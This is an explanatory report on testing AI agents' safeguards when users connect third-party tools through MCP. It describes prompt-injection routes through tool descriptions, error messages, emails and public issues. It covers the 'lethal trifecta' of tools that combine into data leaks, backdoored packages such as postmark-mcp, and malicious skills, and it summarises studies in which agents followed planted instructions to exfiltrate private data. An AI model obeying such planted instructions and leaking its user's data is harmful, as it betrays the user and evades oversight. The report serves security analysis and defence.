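# Testing AI agent safeguards when users can connect any third-party tool

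## How agents reach outside tools and what a launch claim says

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, which are functions that read data or act on something outside the model. Companies that offer agents usually build a few tools themselves, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Many also let users connect tools that others wrote, such as a link to a mailbox or a company database. A developer tests an agent's safeguards before release, with the tools the agent has at that point. Users then add other tools, and the resulting agent can read and do things that the tested agent could not. It is an open question in AI security and governance how far the developer's statements at launch still apply to that agent.

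### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot without tools takes in text and produces text. That text may contain useful instructions, but another process has to follow them, as OpenAI noted in *ChatGPT plugins*, its 2023 announcement of the first outside tools for its chatbot. Without tools, a person has to do this. Granados (2026), in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, describes the user as the model's hands, opening the calendar, creating the ticket and sending the email one step at a time, while the model guesses at whatever it cannot see.

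The application around the model gives it a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it expects. To use one, the model writes a tool call, a short structured message containing the tool's name and the inputs, which programmers call arguments. The application recognises the message, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's context, the text from which the model produces its next output. The model never accesses a mailbox or database directly. An agent repeats this process as often as the task requires.

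An assistant might come with two tools from its developer, a browser and a code runner. A user then adds connectors for mail and for an issue tracker, where a software team records bugs and requests. A connector links an agent to an outside service and gives it one or more tools. The mail connector, for example, might provide tools for searching the mailbox, reading messages and sending them. The user asks the assistant to find this week's customer complaints and file an issue for each. The assistant searches the mail, reads the messages, writes a title and summary for each complaint and creates the issues.

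Both additions are ordinary. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* list plugins for Apple's iCloud Mail and Calendar in October 2026. *GPT Actions*, OpenAI's documentation for an earlier kind of connection, uses filing a ticket in the issue tracker Jira as a standard example.

### One session, step by step

Many agent products now connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. The *host* is the application that runs the model, such as a desktop assistant or a code editor. The *server* is the program that describes tools to the host and executes them, on the user's machine or somebody else's. For each server, the host creates a *client*, a component that exchanges messages only with that server. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) specifies that the host keeps the full conversation, handles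 user consent and enforces security rules, and that a server should receive only the information it needs.

With the issue tracker as the server, the Model Context Protocol walkthrough for developers comes down to these steps:

1. The user adds the tracker and signs in, and the host creates a client for the tracker's server. The client can ask which protocol versions and features the server supports.
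2. The client requests the tool list. For each tool the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which is a formal list of the inputs the tool accepts. One entry might be `create_issue`, with the description "Creates an issue in a project" and inputs for the project, title and body.
3. The host merges this list with the tools from every other server and gives the model access to the whole catalogue.
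4. The model compares the user's request with the descriptions, picks `create_issue` and fills in the arguments.
5. The host intercepts the call and sends it through the client to the server.
6. The server executes the call, here by writing a new record into the tracker, and returns a result. If it lacks something, such as a username, it can return a request for that instead, and the client repeats the call with the answer.
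7. The host adds the result to the model's context, and the model either calls another tool or replies to the user.

A person may be able to intervene between steps 4 and 5. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that governs these exchanges, a human should always be able to deny a call, and the host should show the inputs before sending them. In technical standards, "should" marks a recommendation and "must" a requirement, so one host may ask for approval before every call while another never asks. The same tracker can therefore have quite different protection in two products.

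Servers can also add or alter tools after the user has connected. They can notify clients that subscribe to such changes, but delivery isn't guaranteed, so a well-designed host also fetches the tool list again from time to time. The list may also depend on the account making the request, so a tester with a read-only login might never see the tools available to an administrator.

### Where outsiders' text reaches the model

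In this sequence, text that the developer did not write reaches the model at two points: with the tool's description and with its result.

The description, written by whoever wrote the server, arrives in step 3, before anyone has called the tool. It should explain when the tool is useful, but the model receives it as ordinary text, so a hostile author can include instructions, such as telling the model to send a copy of every new issue to a second address. Tool names and input labels reach the model the same way. Servers can also attach annotations, which are short declarations about how a tool behaves, such as that it is harmless. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

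Many more people can write the results that arrive in step 7. Even if the mail connector's author is honest and the code has no faults, the connector returns email, which anyone who knows the user's address can send. A public issue tracker returns whatever strangers have typed into it. Error messages also reach the model, since hosts should pass them on so that it can correct its inputs and try again. The specification requires servers to sanitise their outputs and recommends that clients validate results before passing them to the model, but it offers no test for telling a harmful sentence from a harmless one. A developer can learn a good deal about a server's author by inspecting its code and descriptions, but very little about the people whose messages the server will later deliver.

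### From plugins to open directories

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to outside tools in 2023, calling them plugins. Twelve companies, including Expedia, Slack and Zapier, supplied the first third-party plugins. OpenAI also hosted two restricted plugins of its own, a browser that could fetch pages but not submit forms and a code interpreter that had no internet access. Each third-party plugin came with a manifest, a file containing one description for people and another for the model. The user and the model could therefore each choose a plugin based on a description the other never read.

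In November 2023, OpenAI introduced custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that anyone could build without writing code. *Introducing GPTs* (2023) says that developers could add *actions*, which connected a GPT to outside databases, mailboxes or shops and could reuse an existing plugin's manifest. OpenAI's *Configuring actions in GPTs* gives December 11, 2026 as the standard retirement date for custom GPTs and says that their actions will not transfer automatically to the replacement.

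Plugins and actions both belonged to one company's product. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) says a common standard was needed because every new data source required its own custom implementation. Anthropic also published ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and other services. A tool author could write a server once and offer it to every host that supported MCP, without writing for a particular agent or dealing with that agent's developer.

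Companies then built directories on top of the protocol. OpenAI began accepting MCP-based apps for a reviewed directory in December 2025 (*Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT*, 2025). Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that the directory for its assistant Claude listed more than 950 servers by July 2026. OpenAI has since brought back the word "plugin", which now means a package that can hold an MCP server, skills, or both (*Plugin architecture*). A skill is a folder with a file of written instructions and, where needed, scripts and templates. Installing somebody else's skill gives the model that person's instructions without a server, and those instructions can tell the agent to use tools it already has.

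Users can connect tools from outside a directory. According to OpenAI's help pages, ChatGPT users can add a custom MCP server if their account and workspace policies permit it, after acknowledging a risk warning for each one. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode* describes developer mode, a setting that gives full access to MCP tools for both reading and writing, as "powerful but dangerous". A set of tools is an open ecosystem if outsiders can add to it or change it without the developer testing the result.

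Before the latest version of MCP, dated July 28, 2026, a client using a remote server began with a handshake, and the server could issue a session identifier that every later request had to carry. The new version removes both (Model Context Protocol, 2026), so "session" is now only an informal term for the exchanges from connection to last result. Each request includes its own version and capability data, and any copy of the server can answer it. A server that has to remember something, such as a shopping basket, now returns an identifier that the model passes back in later calls. If the server requires no login, anyone who has that identifier can use it to access the stored data, and the identifier is in the model's context.

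Model Context Protocol's *2026-07-28 release candidate* (2026) also allows servers to ask the user for something only while they are processing a request from the client, a limit that earlier versions merely recommended. It tightens the rules for authorisation too, but descriptions and results still reach the model as they did before.

### Two adversaries

Before the 2023 plugin launch, OpenAI had red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) test plugins without safeguards. They found ways to carry out prompt injection, send fraudulent and spam emails, get around safety restrictions and misuse information that reached the plugin. Such attacks can involve two different adversaries.

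One source of harm is the user, who might ask the example assistant to collect a stranger's home address and daily movements with the browser and then send threats through the mail connector. Measures against this kind of use are called *misuse safeguards*. They are training the model to refuse, running classifiers that flag harmful requests or outputs, and suspending accounts.

The other adversary is an outsider who hijacks an honest user's agent through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content the agent reads to make it act against the user's wishes. For example, an email might contain an instruction for any AI assistant to forward the latest invoices to an unfamiliar address. Willison (2023), a software developer who blogs about language models, reported the first working demonstration he had seen against ChatGPT plugins. In it, security researcher Johann Rehberger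 had ChatGPT fetch a web page through a third-party plugin, and instructions on the page led to the theft of private data, even though the user had only asked to read a website.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) treats prompt injection and harmful users separately. A system card is a developer's report on the tests and safeguards behind a release. This one covers a product much like the example assistant, with a remote browser, a terminal for running code, and connectors. To guard against prompt injection, OpenAI trained the model to ignore planted instructions, ran automated monitors and filters, had the agent ask for confirmation before certain actions, restricted the terminal's network access, and switched off ChatGPT's memory. To guard against harmful users, it trained the model to refuse harmful requests, blocked certain websites, and planned automated and human review of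 suspected abuse. The card lists "Watch mode", which pauses the agent on sensitive sites when the user stops paying attention, under both headings.

Most of these measures work against either a malicious user or a hostile web page, and do little about the other. An honest user can decline a confirmation request for an unexpected email, but a malicious user who asked for the email will approve it, and can also sit through watch mode. Suspending an account stops a repeat offender but has no effect on whoever wrote a hostile web page, who may not have an account. Refusal training carries over only partly, because a request to forward an invoice is ordinary and becomes an attack only because of who wrote it. A high score against one adversary is therefore weak evidence of protection against the other.

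### The parts of a claim

A pre-launch claim is a developer's statement, made before release, about how well safeguards work and in which configurations. A *configuration* is one model with one set of connected tools, permissions and safeguards. To be checkable, a claim has to specify the harm it concerns, the attacker, the configuration and the level of protection. Two results from the ChatGPT agent card, one for each adversary, can be taken apart in this way:

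| Part of the claim | Theft of data by planted instructions | High-stakes financial tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | The agent fetches sensitive data and passes it on | The agent carries out a task such as an account transfer |
| Attacker | An outsider whose content appears in the visual browser | The user |
| Configuration | The model with the visual browser, without the product's other defences | ChatGPT agent; the result specifies no particular tool |
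| Level of protection | Resisted in 67% of cases | Refused in 89% of cases |

Measured resistance can vary widely when only the type of harm changes. With the same model and visual browser, OpenAI measured 95% resistance to irrelevant instructions, 78% to attempts to steal data already in the conversation, and 67% to attempts to steal data the agent would first have had to fetch. A developer who claimed only that its agent "resists prompt injection" could mean any of these three results.

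The claim also needs to describe the attacker, including how many attempts the attacker gets. Many studies report an *attack success rate*, which may be the share of attempts that succeed or the share of scenarios in which the attacker succeeds at least once. The two can differ enormously. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker with a hundred attempts would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

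OpenAI cautions that its four prompt-injection figures measure the model's behaviour and not the full set of defences, so the complete product may have done better. All four come from attacks that arrived through a browser. OpenAI says an injection could steal data from connectors, but none of the figures covers an attack that arrives through a connector, for example in an email.

A complete claim for the example assistant might be that an outsider who controls one web page, and can rewrite it a hundred times, gets the assistant to send out private data in at most 2% of test scenarios when the browser and code runner are connected and confirmations are on. If the user then connects the mailbox, there is more private data to steal and a new way to send it out, and the attacker can use an email instead of a web page. Connecting the tracker lets another group of people write text that the assistant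 reads. The developer measured the 2% rate with neither the mailbox nor the tracker connected, and has not measured the rate with either or both.

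## Where first-party tools end and third-party tools begin

A developer could keep the untested mailbox and tracker out of its launch claim by limiting the claim to first-party tools, which it writes and runs itself. In the example these are the browser and the code runner. A third-party tool is one that anybody else writes or runs, whether or not the developer has reviewed it. This boundary settles who is responsible for a tool's code, but a test result depends on more than the code. "First-party" joins four questions that can have different answers:

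- Who wrote the tool? A hostile author can put theft in the code or hidden instructions in the description.
- Who runs it? The operator receives every argument the model sends, and can replace the software without the host noticing.
- Who writes the content it returns? Those people can attempt prompt injection even if the author and the operator are honest.
- Who can change it after testing? Anyone who can do so can make the test result out of date.

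For a calculator that runs on the developer's own computers, the answer to all four questions is the developer. Few of the tools people want in an agent are like that, because people usually connect a tool to reach someone else's data or service.

### Five hard cases

| Tool | Who wrote it | Who runs it | Who writes what it returns | Who can change it after testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own browser, reading a stranger's page | The developer | The developer | Anyone who can publish a page or comment on one | The developer; site owners can change the pages |
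| A mail company's official connector | The mail company | The mail company | Anyone who sends the user mail | The mail company |
| A server listed in a reviewed directory | Its owner | Usually its owner | The owner, and anyone whose text the service stores | The owner, and anyone who takes over the owner's account |
| A server the user wrote | The user | The user | Whoever writes the files or services it reads | The user, and the authors of any code it downloads |
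| A skill that is only text | Its author | Nobody; the agent follows it using other tools | It returns nothing; the author wrote the text the model reads | Whoever can replace the file |

The browser is first-party on every count except content, which was the route of every attack behind OpenAI's injection figures for ChatGPT agent.

Calling the mail connector "official" only means that the company behind the mail service also wrote the connector. Google's Gmail server is a first-party tool in Google's own assistant and a third-party tool in everyone else's. Another developer could write and host its own Gmail connector and so control the code and its updates, but the connector would still bring in the same mail from strangers.

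A server that the user wrote is third-party, and the agent's developer has never seen it. An honest user may still have better reason to trust it than a listed server, because they wrote it and decide when it changes. But if the user is the adversary, an attacker wrote the tool.

A text-only skill fits the four questions least well because it has no code to scan and no operator. It can direct tools the agent already has, so a claim limited to first-party tools has to specify whether skills are allowed.

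### What directory reviewers check

For many third-party tools, a directory's review is the only outside check. To list a plugin with an MCP server in the directory that ChatGPT shares with OpenAI's coding agent Codex, a developer must first verify their identity with OpenAI, then prove control of the server's domain by publishing a token there. OpenAI connects to the server and scans its tools. OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* also calls for a test account with sample data, a video walkthrough, and eight test cases written by the developer, five in which the plugin should act and three in which it should not. These cases can show that the plugin does what its developer promises, but a hostile developer has no reason to include one that would expose the plugin.

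OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* require a tool's description to match its behaviour. The description must not ask for secrets, conceal what the tool does or influence the model's choice between plugins. Developers must declare whether each tool only reads data, whether it can do something irreversible and whether it reaches the open internet. The guidelines also forbid a generic tool that looks up and runs operations the developer has not listed separately for review. OpenAI automatically scans skills.

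Anthropic scans every submitted server for policy compliance and by default lists it as a "Community" connector. An automatic process then selects some of the listings that look highly useful to Claude's users for "Verified" review, in which people run a functional test of each tool. Because this selection is based on usefulness rather than risk, human reviewers might never test a little-used connector with destructive tools. Once connected, a Community connector has the same capabilities as any other connector with the same permissions.

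The same written criteria apply to both labels. Anthropic rejects descriptions that tell Claude to call software the user did not request, that send it elsewhere for instructions on how to behave, or that contain hidden or encoded text. It applies such rules to both skill folders and servers. It also generally excludes software that transfers money.

The open MCP Registry is a separate public catalogue that, unlike Anthropic's directory, requires proof of domain ownership. This ties each listing to whoever controls the domain, which is useful evidence against impersonation, but a domain's rightful owner can still publish a harmful tool.

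### What the companies disclaim

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its review as a guarantee of safety. Anthropic tells users that verification "isn't a security audit" and that Verified status means only that a connector met the policy at the time of review. Anthropic made a stronger claim in an earlier version of the same page, *Connector verification*, where it wrote that it had reviewed Verified connectors "for quality and security". It now writes that it has tested their tools for quality and compatibility.

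OpenAI describes its vetting of third-party apps differently in two documents. Its *Service terms*, updated on November 13, 2026, describe these apps as "not developed or verified by OpenAI", and users agree to use them at their own risk. *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's help page for workspace administrators, states that apps in the company's approved registry "have been reviewed before availability". Both statements can be true if reviewing a tool means checking it against the directory's rules and verifying it means vouching for it. An administrator who has read only the help page could easily miss the difference.

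The contracts with tool authors make the same distinction. OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* and Anthropic's directory terms allow each company to test a listed tool at any time but do not oblige it to monitor the tool. The tool's author agrees to cover claims against the company that arise from the tool. A listing is therefore some evidence that a tool passed certain checks on a certain date. A developer that wants to make a launch claim about listed tools has to support it with its own tests, because the listing process does not measure how often an attack succeeds.

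### When a listed tool changes

The names, signatures and descriptions of published tools were once "locked for safety" until a resubmission passed review, according to an OpenAI rule quoted by a participant in *Widget uri versioning and app resubmission*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. OpenAI now scans published servers daily and handles each tool separately, according to its *Remote MCP server review requirements*. A tool its owner has deleted disappears at the next scan. A new tool stays unavailable until it passes automated checks, and a changed tool keeps its old definition until the new one passes. Developers can therefore correct descriptions faster, and an automated check can approve a change that once needed a fresh submission.

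The scans cover what the model reads about a tool before calling it. OpenAI keeps the tool's definition but no copy of the server's code. Every call goes to the live server, so changes to that code take effect before any scan can detect them. If the owner of the issue tracker changed `create_issue` to also send each new issue to another company, the name, description and schema would stay the same, and a comparison of definitions would show no difference. The text in a tool's results can also change at any time without a new scan or submission.

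Custom servers, which users add by address, don't go through directory review. OpenAI makes the customer responsible for vetting them. In a managed workspace, ChatGPT uses a "frozen" snapshot of the server's tools and inputs, and an administrator has to review and publish any later change. A person may therefore check changes to a custom server's definitions when no one would check the same changes to a listed plugin. This snapshot doesn't contain the server's code either.

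Anthropic does not review custom connectors, and users can't always recognise one. According to Anthropic's *Get started with custom connectors using remote MCP*, a custom connector usually has a "Custom" label, but one whose address is on the same domain as a directory listing appears under the listed service's name and branding. Conversely, if a provider moves its listed server to a new address, existing connections keep working but start to appear as custom.

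### Li and Gao's survey of six registries

Many servers come from registries with far weaker checks than these directories. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, collected 67,057 servers from six public registries in late June and early July 2025. Smithery, which specialises in MCP, and npm, the main package repository for JavaScript, store the servers' files themselves. The other four (mcp.so, MCP Market, MCP Store and Pulse MCP) are indexes that link to files elsewhere, almost always on GitHub. Some links lead to the same project, so the total counts some servers more than once.

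An index can keep a link after the project behind it is gone. GitHub lets anyone register the name of a deleted account after 90 days. An attacker who does so can recreate the missing project, and the attacker's server will appear in the index as the original author's. Li and Gao found 1,379 dead links, and for 212 of them the account name was available to register.

Renamed accounts create a similar risk. GitHub forwards visitors from the old name to the new one, but the forwarding stops if someone else claims the old name and recreates the project under it. Li and Gao counted 304 such cases. Together, the 516 cases are about 1% of the 52,539 servers on the four indexes.

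Some owners had also exposed their credentials. On mcp.so, Li and Gao found nine GitHub access tokens in 5,659 public configuration examples, and five of the tokens still worked. A working token could let a stranger rewrite the owner's public projects, including the server. When Li and Gao repeated the search after reporting the leak, they found only one token, and it had expired.

On npm, Li and Gao found 408 groups of MCP packages whose names differed only in an added element such as "-mcp" or "-mcp-server". In 80.6% of the groups, different developers maintained the packages. Most of these similar names may be innocent, but a user who picks the wrong package installs a stranger's code. These conditions would make an attack possible, though Li and Gao do not report that anyone had exploited them.

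Li and Gao wrote MCPInspect to examine the servers themselves. The program extracts the tools from a server's source code, runs a standard vulnerability scanner and searches the tool descriptions for suspicious wording. It flagged 833 servers across the four indexes as having exploitable code. Li and Gao checked 41 flagged servers from mcp.so by hand and confirmed 37. One of the 833 was a charting server that passed the model's argument straight to a function that executes text as a program. An honest developer can easily make such a mistake, and an attacker who gets text in front of the model can then try to exploit it.

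MCPInspect flagged only 18 servers for their descriptions. Most were demonstrations, such as a deliberately vulnerable server for teaching. Five had descriptions instructing the model to call other tools, apparently because their developers did not know that the host might pick the wrong tool. The small number is weak evidence that hostile descriptions are rare, because MCPInspect searches for variants of "ignore previous instruction" and for labels such as "important" that attract the model's attention, and an attacker can avoid both.

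Attacks may work better through a tool's error messages than through its description. Li and Gao also connected their own hostile test servers to four desktop hosts (Cursor, Windsurf, Cline and Claude Desktop), running up to three models on each. They planted a request in either a tool's description or an error message, for instance to read a private key file and pass its contents as an argument. Across ten combinations of host and model, with five runs of each, the agent misused the host's built-in tools in 84% of runs when the request was in the description and 96% when it was in the error message.

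Li and Gao ran these trials to show that the attacks were feasible, and the models they used (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) are now old, so the percentages should not be applied to current products. The difference between the two routes matters more for review, because the error message comes from the live server during a call and a reviewer who reads only the stored definition will never see it. The tools the agent misused were the host's own, which a developer would count as first-party.

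### Postmark-mcp and ClawHub

An attacker can also publish a working tool, wait for people to adopt it and then change it. In 2025 somebody unconnected with Postmark, a company that delivers email for other businesses' software, published an npm package named postmark-mcp, which let an agent send mail through a Postmark account. Koi Security reported that September that the early versions had worked as expected. Version 1.0.16 added a single line that put an outside address in the blind-copy field of every message. From then on the attacker received whatever the agent sent, which might include invoices or password resets.

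Li and Gao point out that many configurations start a server with a command that fetches the latest release from npm each time, so users did not have to do anything to receive the new version. The tool's description could stay the same because the tool still sent email. A functional test would have passed because the intended recipient still got the message. To catch the change, somebody would have had to read the new code or check where the mail went.

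An attacker can use a skill's written instructions to cause harm. ClawHub is a public registry of skills for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. When Koi Security examined 2,857 skills there in early 2026, it identified 341 (about 12%) as malicious and attributed 335 of them to one campaign. The campaign's skills looked like ordinary additions, such as cryptocurrency trackers or video tools. Their documentation listed a "prerequisite" for the user to install first, which was malware that stole passwords and other data.

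Software documentation often tells people to install something, so a word search like MCPInspect's would probably have missed these skills. A reviewer would have had to follow the instructions and inspect the program they led to. Anthropic's rule against fetching behavioural instructions from external sources addresses a related trick, in which the skill stays clean but its author later changes the file it points to.

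### Signatures, pinned versions and attested admission

Several technical measures deal with who can change a tool after testing. A digital signature is a value computed from a file with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can use it to check that the file is unaltered. If a reviewer signs a tool's name, description and schema, the host can detect any later edit to them. With *pinning*, the host records an exact version, or a fingerprint of the contents, and refuses anything else until somebody approves it. OpenAI's frozen workspace snapshots pin tool definitions.

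Signing releases would not have stopped the attack through postmark-mcp, because the attacker was the package's author and could have validly signed version 1.0.16. A host pinned to an earlier version would never have run the added line. However, pinning also blocks fixes, which most of the 833 servers that Li and Gao flagged need. It works best for code on the user's own machine, because a remote server's operator can replace the code behind a pinned tool definition.

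A host can also check a server before using it. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes a system built to let an agent called Enclawed use Google's Gmail, Calendar and Drive servers. The server publishes a small signed document with its identity and its *clearance*, the sensitivity of the data it may handle. Before the first tool call, the host checks that it trusts the signing key, that the key has not expired and that its holder may vouch for that clearance. It then verifies the signature and compares the clearance with what the task requires. A failed check blocks the server in the stricter of Enclawed's two editions but only triggers a warning in the open edition.

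The host keeps a list of permitted tools for each admitted server and refuses calls to any others before a request leaves the machine. For Gmail, the list includes searching message threads and creating drafts. If a planted instruction leads the agent to call `delete_everything`, the host refuses the call, even if the server advertises such a tool. Google publishes no clearance document for Enclawed, so a signed extension on the host's side supplies the Gmail server's address and the list.

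In Metere's tests, the system rejected every forged document and every disguised tool name. This is good evidence that the admission check works as designed, but it does not show what happens after a server is admitted. The signature covers the server's identity, version, clearance and permitted addresses. It does not cover the code or the tool definitions, so an operator could alter a permitted tool and keep a valid document. Metere states that the system does not stop an admitted server from misbehaving within its permitted tools or inspect the content passing through. A hostile email can still reach the model through the permitted search tool.

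Signatures, pins and admission checks can show that a tool is the one somebody reviewed, but not that it is safe to use with other tools, whose descriptions the model reads at the same time. Anthropic forbids descriptions that conflict with other software in its directories, but users can connect a listed server alongside a custom one that no reviewer has seen.

Li and Gao found an email server on mcp.so whose description of its `list_emails` tool included an instruction to call `mark_email_as_handled` afterwards, which would remove the message from the inbox. That is reasonable when no other server is connected. But when two servers offered tools with the same name, the version of Cursor that Li and Gao tested always ran the one that came first in its list, whichever one the model had chosen. If a server earlier in the list also had a tool called `mark_email_as_handled`, Cursor would run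 that tool instead, whatever it did. This could happen even if both servers had valid signatures and were running the versions that reviewers had approved.

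## How harmless tools combine into a data leak

In Li and Gao's email example, two tools could interfere with each other because they had the same name. Tools can also combine into a data leak when their names are all different, their code has no faults and each one works as described. To steal a user's data through an agent, an outsider needs the agent to do three things: read text the outsider wrote, read the private data, and send that data somewhere the outsider can collect it. A tool with only one of these abilities is usually harmless by itself, and it looks harmless to a reviewer who examines it alone.

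### The three abilities

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Willison considers it dangerous because a model cannot reliably tell the user's instructions from instructions in a web page or an email. The ability to send data out is easy to overlook. Any tool that makes a web request can send data out, because the address of the requested page or image can contain data. A link that the agent shows to the user can do the same if the user clicks it.

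The example assistant's possible tools compare as follows:

| Tool | Reads outsiders' text | Reads private data | Sends data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, not signed in to any account | Yes | No | Yes, in the addresses it requests |
| Code runner without internet access | No | Only files the user supplies | No |
| Mail connector that can only search and read | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mail connector that can also send | Yes | Yes | Yes |
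| Issue tracker with public and private projects | Yes | Yes | Yes, by writing to a public project |

At launch the assistant has the browser and the code runner. A hostile page can feed the model instructions and the browser can send data out, but there is little to steal beyond the conversation and any files the user has supplied. Suppose the user then adds the mail connector that can only search and read. A reviewer might approve it because it can't send anything, but the assistant can now search a mailbox and put what it finds into a web address. If the user asks for a summary of the day's mail and one message contains planted instructions, the assistant might look up an old invoice and then request a page on the attacker's site with the invoice details in the address, even though the mail connector and the browser are both working as intended.

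Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found leaks of this kind, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The companies fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. A company can do that for a fixed set of tools, but a user who adds another tool may open a new route. Willison therefore advises users never to combine the three abilities. This would rule out a lot of useful work, such as filing customers' emailed complaints in a public issue tracker, which requires all three.

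### The GitHub demonstration

One connector can have all three abilities. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) reports a demonstration with the official server of GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code. Invariant Labs, which sells security tools for agents, set up an account with several private repositories and one public one. Anyone can open an issue in a public repository, so the researchers opened an issue that contained planted instructions.

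Acting as the account's owner, they then asked Claude 4 Opus, running in Claude Desktop, to look at the open issues. The model read the planted issue, fetched information from the private repositories and put it into a pull request (a proposed code change) in the public repository, where anyone could read it. The pull request included the names of private projects, the owner's plan to move to South America and the owner's salary.

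The GitHub server had no bug, and the agent only did things that the account's owner was allowed to do. Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub alone could not fix the problem by patching the server. Claude Desktop asks for confirmation of each tool call by default, so an attentive user might have stopped the leak, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow". The researchers attacked their own account, and one success doesn't show how often the attack would work. It does show that data can leak without a hostile or altered server.

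GitHub (2025) later began scanning for secrets, such as access tokens, in tool calls that involve public repositories. The scan can catch credentials because they have recognisable formats. Most of what leaked in the demonstration, such as a salary and a plan to move abroad, has no such format and would probably still get through.

### A survey of 12,230 tools

*Mind Your Server* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) measured how common the three abilities are across 1,360 servers from Pulse MCP, MCP Market and a public list called Awesome MCP Servers. The study included only servers packaged so that a user can start them with a single command. A program connected to each server and requested its tool list, which produced a total of 12,230 tools.

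A language model read the descriptions and input schemas of all the tools on a server together and decided which of the three abilities each tool had. People then spent 71 hours checking its decisions. Because a description can be wrong and a tool can fail, Zhao and colleagues also ran the tools that appeared to have at least one of these abilities. They used the code editor Cursor as the host, and a program simulating a keyboard and mouse typed in a request naming each tool.

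A tool counted as reading outsiders' text if the outside content appeared in the chat. It counted as reading private data if it returned something like a confidential file or a message history, and it counted as sending data out if the call transmitted private data. A model first judged the tools from the chat logs, and people spent another 143 hours checking its judgements.

| Ability | Tools (of 12,230) | Servers (of 1,360) |
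|---|---|---|
| Reads outsiders' text | 487 | 128 |
| Reads private data | 406 | 155 |
| Sends data out | 190 | 96 |
| At least one of these | 1,062 | 370 |
| All three | 2 | 2 |

Of the 1,062 tools, 1,043 had a single ability. Only two could leak data without being combined with others. One of the two runs whatever command the model writes, so it can download a page, read a file and upload the file.

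Different kinds of server tend to supply different abilities. Information-retrieval servers were the largest group among those that read outsiders' text, software-development servers among those that read private data, and communication and email servers among those that sent data out. Someone who installs one of each for ordinary reasons could easily end up with all three abilities.

Choosing one tool for each ability gives 487 × 406 × 190 = 37,567,180 possible chains. These are combinations of tools, not demonstrated attacks. For a chain to leak data, one user has to connect all its tools, an attacker has to get text in front of the agent, and the model has to follow the instructions in that text.

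The counts behind this figure are probably too low. About 30% of the servers needed access tokens that were hard to get, for example because signing up required a credit card. Others needed a complicated setup or did not run reliably. A tool that reads a mailbox should count as reading both private data and outsiders' text, but only three of the 54 communication and email servers had a tool counted as reading outsiders' text. The survey also left out servers that run only remotely, which many users now connect through directories.

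### Ten chains in practice

Zhao and colleagues then tested whether such chains work. They picked ten tools for each ability, favouring popular servers, and built ten chains. Nine chains joined tools from different servers, and one used three tools from a single Microsoft 365 server. For each chain, they planted instructions in content that the agent would read, then asked Cursor to do a routine task, such as fetching a web page. They checked whether private data reached a destination they controlled. They ran each chain ten times with Cursor's default model setting.

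Nine of the ten chains leaked data at least once, but even the three that leaked most often did so in only six to eight of their ten runs. The chain that never leaked combined a web crawler, a work-planning tool and a tool that publishes the names of music collections. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the tools being so unrelated that it was hard to get the model to call them in sequence. Many of the 37.6 million possible chains are likely to be just as mismatched.

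They also tested one chain, a web fetcher, a file reader and a Gmail sender, with different models. They used three hosts and three wordings of the planted instructions, and ran each combination five times. Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked data in 35 of 45 runs, DeepSeek R1 in 25 of 30, Claude 3.5 Haiku in nine of 45 and GPT-4.1 in one of 45. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet leaked nothing in 45 runs each.

The tools were the same throughout, so the models' behaviour accounts for most of the difference. The two zeros may be a sign that better training helps, but they are weak evidence that either model is immune. If a model leaked in 5% of runs and the runs were independent, 45 runs would still produce no leak about one time in ten. Zhao and colleagues also used the same three wordings for every model, whereas a real attacker could keep rewriting the text until it worked.

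### How the risk grows with each server

The most widely quoted figures on combined servers come from Pynt (2025), a company that sells API security products. *Quantifying Risk Exposure Across 281 MCPs*, written by Yosef for the company, examined popular MCP setups from public documentation and open-source agent frameworks. Of these setups, 72% exposed a sensitive capability, such as writing files or running code, and 13% accepted input from untrusted sources. Pynt classed the 9% that did both as high-risk.

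Pynt then estimated that the share of high-risk systems rises from 9% with one server to 36% with two, 52% with three and 92% with ten. *MCP Poses Security Risks*, a DeepLearning.AI summary, gives 71% for five servers and notes that Yosef did not disclose the formula.

Risk would grow with the number of servers even if they never interacted. If each server independently had a 9% chance of being high-risk by itself, the chance that at least one of *n* servers was high-risk would be 1 − 0.91ⁿ. That gives 17% for two servers and 61% for ten, well below the company's figures. The excess might come from servers working in combination, with one taking in hostile text and another carrying out the sensitive action.

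We can use the published percentages to calculate how much combining servers adds to the risk. Of individual servers, 87% take no untrusted input, 28% have no sensitive capability and 24% have neither. In a random set of *n* servers, the chance that both traits appear somewhere in the set is therefore 1 − 0.87ⁿ − 0.28ⁿ + 0.24ⁿ.

| Number of servers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
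| Pynt's estimate | 9% | 36% | 52% | 71% | 92% |
| Independent accumulation from 9% | 9% | 17% | 25% | 38% | 61% |
| Both traits somewhere in a random set | 9% | 22% | 33% | 50% | 75% |

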